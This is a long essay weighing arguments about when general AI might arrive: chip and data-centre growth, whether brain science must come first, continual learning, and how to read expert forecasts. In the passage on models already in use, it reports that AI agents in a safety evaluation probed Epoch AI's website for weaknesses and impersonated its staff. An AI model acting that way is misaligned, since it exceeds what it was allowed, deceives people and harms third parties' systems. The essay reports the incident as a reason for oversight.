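Dettmers counts physical work as part of general intelligence because, he says, it makes up the largest economic sector. He thinks robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise than a general robot would be. Many of the remaining jobs, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, are hard to automate and not worth much. At home, he would rather spend two minutes unloading the dishwasher himself than have a robot do it.

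Some of this is about whether anyone would buy the robots, not whether anyone could build them. More importantly, all of it is irrelevant if general intelligence means the ability to do nearly all *intellectual* work. A program without hands can write software, break into a company's computers or pay people to run errands.

The remaining argument, about chips and money, supports a weaker conclusion than "never". It implies that larger training runs will stop producing improvements, but other sources of improvement might continue. For example, Dettmers himself says that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached the level of the leading models with few resources, and that they might build the best model of all if they "innovate beyond scale". He doubts that anyone can do much better than the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, because he thinks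 it is close to the physical optimum. But how much a transformer learns from a given amount of computing also depends on how it is trained.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu works at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. According to *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Together AI's summary of his case, state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together can recover much of the rest. He also argues that the models in use in 2025 lagged behind what the hardware allowed, because developers had trained them on old chips and had yet to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

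The first point is true, but the possible improvement would sustain growth for less time than it seems. If chips went from doing 20% of their possible arithmetic to 100%, useful computing would grow fivefold, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. Reaching a more realistic 40% would provide about five months' growth. The two men agree that chips do so little of their possible arithmetic partly because they are short of data, but they disagree about how far software can fix that.

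Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, sides with Fu in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*. He says that separate doublings add up to a hundredfold gain. That takes between six and seven doublings that don't overlap, and the second step of Dettmers's argument is that improvements in a mature field do overlap. Neither Patel nor Dettmers has shown how many non-overlapping doublings are left.

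Fu's point about lag is stronger. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By November the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and Fu's 20%, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in 19 days, or complete one five times as large in 100 days. So in late 2026 companies had more computing power than any publicly known model had used, and some results of past construction were still to come.

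Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still held the record for the largest known training run a year later, which fits Fu's argument less well. Other companies may have trained larger models without saying so, or put their new chips to other uses. Either way, the fivefold annual growth is an average since 2020 and does not show that the largest runs grew fivefold in 2026.

### What happened to chips

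Dettmers's claim about 2018 is easier to check. Epoch AI divided the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It measured performance as a chip's peak operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the result. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). The average was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

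Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Dettmers, because the P100 came out before the peak he places in 2018 and lacked the special circuits that he accepts as a real one-off gain. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, already had them. On Epoch AI's figures, the GB300, from 2025, gives about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, or roughly 30% more each year. That is much slower than AI companies would like, but it means that performance per dollar did not peak in 2018.

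He could still object that peak speed is useless if memory cannot keep up, and Epoch AI's calculation leaves memory out. Later in 2026 the group built an index for running models that counts memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this measure, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Counting memory therefore made the growth look faster. This is weaker evidence against his fourth step, because he expected gains from connecting chips better to continue into 2026 or 2027, and the faster growth may reflect those gains.

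Growth in AI chip sales has slowed but is far from stopping. The computing power that AI chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The leading clusters have also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2 today.

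### How long fivefold growth can last

If clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, training compute can grow fivefold a year only if something else increases too. Part of the difference has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs can't keep lengthening, because a rival that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a very long one. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months and expects companies to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

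Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But if the total grows 2.5-fold a year and one company's use grows fivefold, that company's share doubles every year. A company that started at 12.5% would be using all of the world's AI computing after three years.

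Dettmers is right about cost, which is the best reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years. Cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. Epoch AI says the trends appear set to continue through 2030, which would require chipmakers to speed up or companies to concentrate far more of their computing in single runs. A drop from fivefold growth to two- or threefold growth seems more likely than an unbroken trend or the halt that Dettmers predicts.

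### Memory chips and electricity

In 2025 factories could make enough of the part of a chip that does arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that production was limited by high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked in layers and placed beside the processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The shortage has since widened. Chip Briefing's *DeepSeek constrained by compute* cites a list of constraints from *The Economist* that includes GPUs, memory chips, ordinary processors, investment in suppliers and public hostility to data centres.

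Dettmers could take the memory shortage as support, since he expected trouble with memory. But building more factories would end the shortage, which is not true of a physical limit. The shortage also counts against his warning that data centres could turn from an asset into a liability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for model-generated text seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

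He compares the limit on computers with a limit on brains. Human brains cannot get bigger, he says, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed two bigger ones. The equivalent limit for data centres is electricity, but companies were still finding more of it in 2026. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt, enough for a million American homes, and take about two years to build. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of this construction, counted 60 gigawatts being built in October 2026 and expected data centres to add 50 in 2027. It thought the shortage could then move from buildings to chips. It called 2027 "largely locked in" and 2028 less secure, mainly because permits in Texas might be frozen for a long time.

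Reports earlier in the year claimed that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 were cancelled or delayed. SemiAnalysis replied that over six months its year-end forecast had changed by about 1% for sites the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented space. The firm's customers have money invested in this industry, and its forecasts for 2027 could be too optimistic, but its count of sites under construction is much better evidence than an argument from general principles.

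SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, report Elon Musk's "conservative" aim of adding 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, possibly more than 10. At their price of $50 billion a gigawatt, this would cost $300 billion to $500 billion in one year, and SpaceX is much less profitable than its rivals. Investors could become unwilling to fund spending on this scale long before electricity runs short.

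### What a halt would do to the date

If chips and data centres stopped growing, the effect would depend on how fast algorithms improve, because better training methods do the same job as more computing. Estimates of that improvement range from Cotra's 30% a year to a newer figure of 200%, which is a tripling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, and found that it fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Dividing by the 49% annual improvement in chips leaves a factor of roughly 3.4 to 6.7. Some of that probably comes from companies cutting their margins, and savings in running a model may not carry over to training one. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on benchmarks was possible only with costlier models.

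The table takes the two lower estimates, which concern training, and shows how long it would take to multiply effective compute by 1,000.

| Yearly growth in computing for the largest runs | If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | If algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.49-fold (chips get cheaper, budgets stay flat) | 10.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 5-fold | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |

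The thousandfold increase is only an example, and nobody knows whether it would be enough. A complete halt in the growth of computing power adds less than four years to the wait if algorithms improve quickly, and more than twenty if they improve slowly. The actual delay would probably fall between these two cases, because researchers need computing power to test new methods and would find fewer if it stopped growing. Someone who wants to postpone safety work because chips are reaching their limits therefore also has to argue that algorithmic progress will slow down.

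### What to look for in 2027

Dettmers deserves credit for giving dates. By late November 2026, the first of his two years was nearly over. Chip sales were still growing, and the capabilities index was still rising at its usual rate. The second year ends in December 2027.

Nvidia's Rubin chips, which follow Blackwell, should be in wide use for training by then. If they do hardly any more useful work per dollar than Blackwell once memory is counted, his third and fourth steps will look much better than they do now. If performance per dollar jumps again, as it did with Blackwell, those steps will look wrong. If Fu is right, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that training runs use will also rise well above 20%.

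A slowdown in construction would be harder to interpret. If companies build fewer gigawatts than SemiAnalysis expects, the reason could be that models no longer earn back the investment, which would support Dettmers, or that Texas has stopped issuing permits, which would not be evidence about physical limits.

The most informative test would compare a model from a training run several times the size of Grok 4's with a smaller model trained by the same methods. Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to do this. A rough substitute is the gap between the leading American companies and developers with less computing. In June 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones, slightly further than in October 2025. If developers with far less computing closed that gap in 2027, scale would matter less than its supporters think. So far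 it seems to help. Chip Briefing reports that the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is short of chips, cannot compete with the leading American ones.

### The models that already exist

If chip production halted, companies would still have the models they had already trained. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the chips from a finished training run can operate enormous numbers of copies. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten imagines a future model that takes a hundred million GPUs to train and fewer than a hundred to run. When training ended, the owner could run more than a million copies on the same machines. The commenter thinks delay makes this worse, because the longer people put off the final model, the more hardware there will be to run it. A halt in chip production would stop that stock from growing, but whoever next found a better training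 method could still use the chips already installed.

Dettmers does not expect people to stop using AI either. In January 2026 he debated Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where both men stressed how useful agents had become. The same month he published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind*, a guide to automating one's own work. It includes his failures, such as an email system he built with agents and found, when he timed it, to be slower than Gmail. He wants AI in every part of the economy, and his reasons for rejecting general intelligence do not rule that out.

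More agents at work means more chances for accidents and fraud, which can happen without further progress in AI. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, agents in a safety evaluation involving the firm Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, in three separate events. They reached no private data. Even if Dettmers is entirely right about chips, someone would still need to keep agents like these away from other people's computers.

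## Whether the brain must be understood first

Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so anyone who expects a long wait for general intelligence needs a reason to think researchers won't find those methods. Some people point to the gap in neuroscience, arguing that nobody can design a mind without first knowing how the brain produces one.

This objection usually mixes three claims: that people must understand the brain before they can build general intelligence, that a machine must copy the brain's mechanisms whether or not anyone understands them, and that today's models lack particular abilities that brains have, such as learning that lasts. Yann LeCun, for example, rejects the first two but still thinks that models lack something essential.

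### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote the best-known version of the objection in 2011, in reply to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument in steps. Faster computers are not enough without the right software, which people could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would happen by 2045.

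He doubted that people would understand the brain in time because of what he called the complexity brake, which makes the work harder as knowledge grows, since each answer reveals something more complicated to explain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he and Greaves say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

Duplicating a brain runs into a similar problem. In an example that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram does not show how the parts work together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that nobody has to understand a brain in order to scan it in detail and run the result. Cannon agreed that the scan would have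 to capture how the brain behaves over time, and suggested that functional magnetic resonance imaging was improving fast enough. But that technique tracks blood flow over seconds, in patches that each contain many thousands of neurons, while a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond. Unsuccessful attempts to simulate a worm from its wiring diagram also suggest that duplication is difficult, so Allen was probably right that it would be slow.

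Allen was less convincing about building intelligence from scratch. He thought AI research was far from success, was not improving exponentially, and would meet the complexity brake too. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition the year after he wrote this. AI Impacts criticises Allen for describing the speed of progress only in words, and says that judging his claims would require comparable measures of progress in AI and in brain science. METR's time horizons now provide such a measure for AI on software work, and they have grown exponentially for years. Neuroscience may well be subject to a complexity brake, but AI has advanced without a full understanding of the brain.

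Allen did not claim that understanding the brain was strictly necessary, since he listed building general intelligence from scratch as an alternative. Anyone who uses his argument today to show that general intelligence is far off has to defend his low opinion of AI research as it stood in 2011.

### Evolution, flight and building without understanding

Evolution produced the human brain, so a blind process can lead to general intelligence. But this doesn't show that such a process can be quick, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and involved an enormous number of animals.

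Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, called pre-training "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from the internet, and Karpathy thinks this is a practical way to give it a lot of ability to start from. But he warns against taking the comparison with evolution far. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution prepared its brain for running. Karpathy says developers are building ghosts rather than animals, because models learn by imitating what people have written.

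Patel objected that people inherit a way of learning more than they inherit knowledge. He put the human genome at three gigabytes, or 2.4 × 10^10 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has at most one bit for every 4,000 of them, far too little to record how strong each one is. The inherited way of learning must therefore fit in a file about the size of a film. That makes it more plausible that researchers could find something equivalent, but it doesn't indicate how long that would take.

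Flight is the other usual example. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without feathers or flapping wings, and without knowing much about birds' muscles. But they did need to understand lift and steering, so they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. The equivalent for intelligence would be a general theory of learning, and researchers have only parts of one. People also still argue about what would count as general intelligence, whereas it was obvious whether an aeroplane had left the ground. Aeroplanes fly much faster than birds but are still worse at some things, such as landing on a branch, and AI could stay similarly uneven for a long time.

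Deep learning itself provides better evidence than either comparison. Karpathy describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on sequences of number pairs, where the pairs in each sequence lay on a straight line. Given a few pairs from a new line and the first number of another pair, the network could supply the second. This learning from examples in the input, without any change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning, and language models acquire it from predicting text. The researchers found something inside their network that resembled gradient descent, the usual training method, but Karpathy still sums up the subject as "Who knows how in-context learning works".

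Engineers have already built a useful kind of learning that they can't fully explain, so understanding doesn't always have to come first. They might still need an idea from neuroscience to get further.

### Imitating a single neuron

A machine might have to copy the brain even if its makers don't understand what they are copying. People who hold this view often cite an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in its final version as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021). An early version of the experiment produced the seven-layer network behind one of the highest estimates of the brain's computing power.

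The three researchers started with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained deep networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes from its incoming spikes alone, adding layers until the predictions were good enough. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that this took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 artificial neurons. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers. According to Nautilus, a network with a single unit was enough to imitate a much simpler model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold.

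Reports of the study give the network's accuracy as 99%, but that figure is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond in which the neuron fires higher than a random one in which it doesn't. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here, because if a neuron fires once a second, a program that always predicts no firing is right 99.9% of the time.

Other researchers soon matched the simulated neuron with much smaller models. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that the original networks, which processed a stretch of recent input all at once, were badly suited to the task. They instead gave their model a set of running totals, each fading at its own rate, and updated them every millisecond. About 20 totals were enough. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each kind of model needed to reach the same standard on the same neuron.

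| Model | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Original deep network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, an older type of network with a memory | 266,000 |
| Spieler's model | 53,000 |
| Spieler's model with synapses grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The smallest model, which is 1,250 times smaller than the original, adds up neighbouring synapses before doing anything more complicated. This is close to the simplification Byrnes had recommended to Dettmers. The original network also did almost as well with four layers as with seven, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. Much of the neuron's apparent complexity came from the tool the first researchers used to measure it.

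Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had anticipated this kind of problem in the discussion below St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*. He pointed out that nobody had tried the reverse experiment, and that it might also take many biological neurons to imitate one artificial neuron, which multiplies decimals exactly. If each kind is bad at imitating the other, needing 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one biological neuron doesn't show which kind is more powerful. Irving also saw no reason why imitating a million neurons together should take a million times as much as imitating one.

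In the same discussion, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared the neuron to a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes a huge amount of computing, but that doesn't make the leaf a computer.

### Whether complicated neurons help

Later work somewhat weakens Kokotajlo's comparison of a neuron to a leaf. In 2026 Beniaguev, Segev and others adjusted the synapses of a simulated rat neuron until it could sort images and sounds, which a leaf can't be trained to do. The simulated neuron did this much better than a simple artificial neuron.

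The same group also compared species. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, reports their finding that human cortical neurons are harder to imitate than those of other mammals, and their suggestion that this helps to explain human intelligence. Their measure, which appears on the data page *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), uses a fixed three-layer network as a yardstick:

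complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) / 2

Here A is the network's ranking score. A score of 0.999 gives a neuron a complexity of 0, a score of 0.99 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.9 gives 1. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes networks doing worse on human than on rat neurons at every number of layers tried. But the index measures how hard a neuron is for one type of network to imitate, and Spieler's results show how much that difficulty can depend on the type.

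Even if human neurons are as powerful as the group believes, a machine may not need anything like them. Segev wants AI developers to replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network. If each replacement contains 1,000 units, a developer with a fixed budget can use only a thousandth as many, so each has to be about 1,000 times as useful to be worth it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that any advantage for AI was an open question. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) begins to test it with networks of Spieler's neurons, varying the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons. The benefit of one brain-like pattern of wiring depended on how complex the neurons were, so copying a single feature of the brain may do little without copying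 others.

The models that write software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games are made of simple artificial neurons, so these abilities evidently did not require copying the brain's cells. Copying them could still turn out to be the easiest way to get some ability that models lack, but the study of one neuron gives no reason to expect this.

### What a model remembers

In October 2025, Karpathy, who used AI agents every day, complained about the abilities they lacked. He wanted an agent to be like an employee or an intern. One failing, he said, was that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

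The cause is that a model holds information in two places. Its weights hold what it learned in training, which Karpathy compares to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Its context, the text of the current task, works more like a person's working memory. Patel gave figures for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its weights store about 0.07 bits per training token, while its context stores 320 kilobytes per token, 35 million times as much. When the task ends, the context is lost and the weights are unchanged.

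Keeping everything in the context takes a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens, or seven or eight novels, takes up 320 gigabytes. If an employee reads and writes 100 million tokens of messages and documents over several years, storing them all this way would take 32 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, and agents can write notes to themselves and look them up later. But someone who relied entirely on notes would have to rediscover much of what an experienced colleague already knows.

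The obvious alternative is to train the weights on new material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), gave a small model a passage to learn, then asked questions without showing it the passage again. After ordinary training on the passage, the model answered 33.5% correctly. After learning to write its own study notes and training on those, it answered 47.0% correctly. But as it took in more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because new training changes the same weights that hold the old knowledge. The experiment used a small model from before the advances of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do now. But catastrophic forgetting is a much older problem, and people don't usually lose old knowledge this way when they learn something new,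 such as a colleague's name.

### Learning from few examples

Models also need far more text than people do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 14, while Llama 3 was trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens. This comparison makes models look less efficient than they are, because the child also learns from sight and touch and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while Llama 3 learned many languages, along with law, medicine and programming. For someone deciding whether a model could do a new job, how quickly it learns on the job matters more than how much text it was trained on beforehand.

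ARC-AGI-3 tests fairly directly whether deep learning can learn from few examples. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the benchmark's unfamiliar games, which shows that deep learning doesn't always need thousands of examples. But Astra did much worse when the testing software removed its reasoning after each move, so it could learn quickly only while it had access to its earlier reasoning.

Games have clear rules and give quick feedback, and models may learn best under these conditions. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that companies pay doctors and other experts huge sums to write example questions and reasoning for each skill they want a model to have. A system with the core of human learning would presumably not need this, since a new doctor learns from a few hundred patients and some advice. This is a good argument, but it shows only that the present method is expensive. Companies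 that can afford the examples might still use them to train models to do most intellectual work.

### LeCun's case against language models

In talks during 2025, LeCun raised the more basic objection that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He thinks text contains too little information to teach them about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models.

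Much of the data the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a system needs repetition to learn what is predictable. But children born blind also develop general intelligence, so the volume of visual data can't be essential. They do learn about the physical world through touch and movement, which language models can't.

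He has also given a mathematical reason to doubt that language models can plan. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of one in a thousand, P is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. The formula is correct, but errors are often recoverable. Patel observed in his conversation with Karpathy that models now detect their mistakes and back up. If a model corrects 99% of its mistakes, e falls to one in 100,000, and P after 10,000 tokens is 90%. The rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can finish is also strong evidence against LeCun's argument.

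LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which predicts what will happen next in a simplified description of a scene, without predicting every pixel. In June 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of recordings from robots, it let a robot arm pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings with a success rate of 65% to 80%. LeCun left Meta at the end of the year to start a company that builds such models.

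A robot arm that fails at least one time in five doesn't understand the physical world as a child does, so LeCun may be right about how much is missing. But V-JEPA 2 is also a deep learning system. LeCun disagrees with other developers about what to train a network on and what it should predict, and he hasn't waited for neuroscientists to explain the brain before trying his own approach. In addition, many kinds of intellectual work require little understanding of the physical world.

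### The bitter lesson

AI researchers have long argued over whether the missing abilities need new ideas or mostly more computing. In a short 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of research to argue that methods that build in human knowledge have eventually lost to general methods that can use ever more computing, chiefly search and learning. Chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. He called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher.

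If Sutton is right, designing a mind from a theory of how brains work is likely to be less effective than using a simpler method with more computing power. That weakens the claim that we must understand or copy the brain to build general intelligence.

Rodney Brooks replied to him the same year, arguing that deep learning still depended on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks do not have to learn this. People also choose and label the data. Patel's post describes a newer example, payments to experts, and compares them to earlier expert systems, whose programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into rules.

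Sutton doubts that language models follow his own lesson. According to Patel, Sutton thinks a machine should learn from its own experience, without labels, as an animal does. Karpathy replied that animals don't really do this, since evolution has already given them many of their abilities before they are born. He would love to see a single algorithm that learned everything from scratch, but isn't sure one exists.

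The lesson is also a poor guide to timing. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess, but it took 47 years for a program using search to beat the world champion. A person can believe that general methods will win and still expect general intelligence to take a long time.

### How much delay the missing abilities justify

Of the three claims about the neuroscience gap, only the claim that models lack certain abilities still supports delay. The clearest example of a missing ability is lasting learning, because nobody has shown a model that keeps learning on the job for months as an employee does. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Karpathy expected progress to come mainly in small steps but thought fundamentally new approaches to learning would eventually be necessary.

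Even so, a missing ability may hold models back less than one would expect. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". Three months later, he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In March he was still describing December as a tipping point (Fortune, 2026), and in May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Agents became far more useful to him without continual learning, which he had not announced was solved.

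A model that never remembers its last task is always in the position of the newcomers whom METR times, and by METR's figures a specialist can be up to ten times faster than they are. If experience gives only this tenfold advantage, a little over three doublings of the time horizon would make up for it, which would take about 13 months at four months per doubling. This rough estimate is probably too low for jobs that depend on knowing particular people or on judgment built up over years, since a newcomer may be unable to do them at any speed.

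A programmer who thinks such jobs make up much of intellectual work has a fair reason to expect general intelligence later. But researchers could solve continual learning at any time, and neuroscience can't be used to predict when. The solution would also make some protective work harder. Companies now test a model before release and can assume that its weights will stay the same afterwards. If a model's weights kept changing as it worked, tests done before release would become less and less reliable as a guide to its behavior, and someone would have to develop ways to check it while it learned.

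## How to weigh forecasts of general intelligence

Nobody can use neuroscience to predict when models will learn on the job, and few programmers can work out how fast chips and training methods will improve. Most therefore have to rely partly on other people's forecasts. In late 2026, forecasts of general intelligence ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagreed and partly because they were predicting different things.

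### How to read a timeline

"AGI by 2030" could mean a model that a company would rather have than its human programmers, or a machine that does every job better and more cheaply than people. The second might come decades after the first. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction in a year. Benaich does score his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

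Many forecasts also have conditions. Some forecasters assume that no company or government will deliberately slow the work down. Others give a date only on the assumption that AGI will arrive at all. Repeating the date without the condition makes the forecast sound bolder than it was.

A forecast's meaning also depends on whether the forecaster is quoting her most likely year or her median. Someone can consistently give 2028 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and put half of her probability after 2032. Her most likely year is then 2028 and her median is 2032. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around its most likely year. According to Longterm Wiki, The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent later compared that year with the group's new median, which exaggerated how far its members had changed their minds.

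### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records at predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

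The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050. This does not mean an even chance by 2050, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. The overall chance is

P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by that year, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance | Age of a programmer who is now 30 |
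|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 43 |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 54 |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 69 |

The experts give roughly a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the time this programmer is 54. If that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057 and about 55% when she turns 65. The superforecasters' estimate reaches 40% slightly earlier, in 2047.

These figures are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions does not give exactly the same result as multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. Experts could argue for years over a system that already meets the definition, or a majority could accept one that does not.

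### How wording changes the answer

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists a question of this kind about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked them to predict how the panel would later judge that progress, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report.

Wording had a much larger effect in a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 and discussed on the blog AI Impacts. They contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Slate Star Codex explains that they asked about nearly the same event in two ways. When they asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the average answer was a 50% chance by 2062. When they asked the same about any *occupation*, the average answer was a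 50% chance by 2139.

The 77-year difference makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The researchers also thought that AI research would take 80 years to automate, longer than any other job on the list, and that automating all jobs would take 125. Individual researchers disagreed just as widely, with several practically certain of human-level AI by 2035 and others giving it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

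The date a survey gives for general intelligence is a poor basis for detailed plans. Changes in the answers to an identical question are more informative, because the wording is the same in both rounds. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, expectations rose modestly, from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of the participants moved by less than a point.

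### The year of 10% probability

A median date is a bad deadline, because people who aim to have safeguards ready by then will be late half the time. Some campaigners for a treaty against superintelligent AI argue for using the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 10% instead. If the experts' probability rises evenly between 2026 and 2039, that year is about 2032, roughly 25 years before the chance reaches 50%.

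One difficulty is that forecasters know least about the early tail of a timeline. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance of something that has never happened, but on the same assumption the experts' figures reach 5% in 2029 and 15% only in late 2035. The tail also depends on how the question is worded. The task question in 2017 produced a 10% chance by 2026, while the occupation question produced a 20% chance by 2037. Someone who followed the 10% rule in 2017 would have tried to finish preparing this year. No machine yet does every task better than people, but that doesn't show the rule failed, since nine out of ten such deadlines should pass without AGI.

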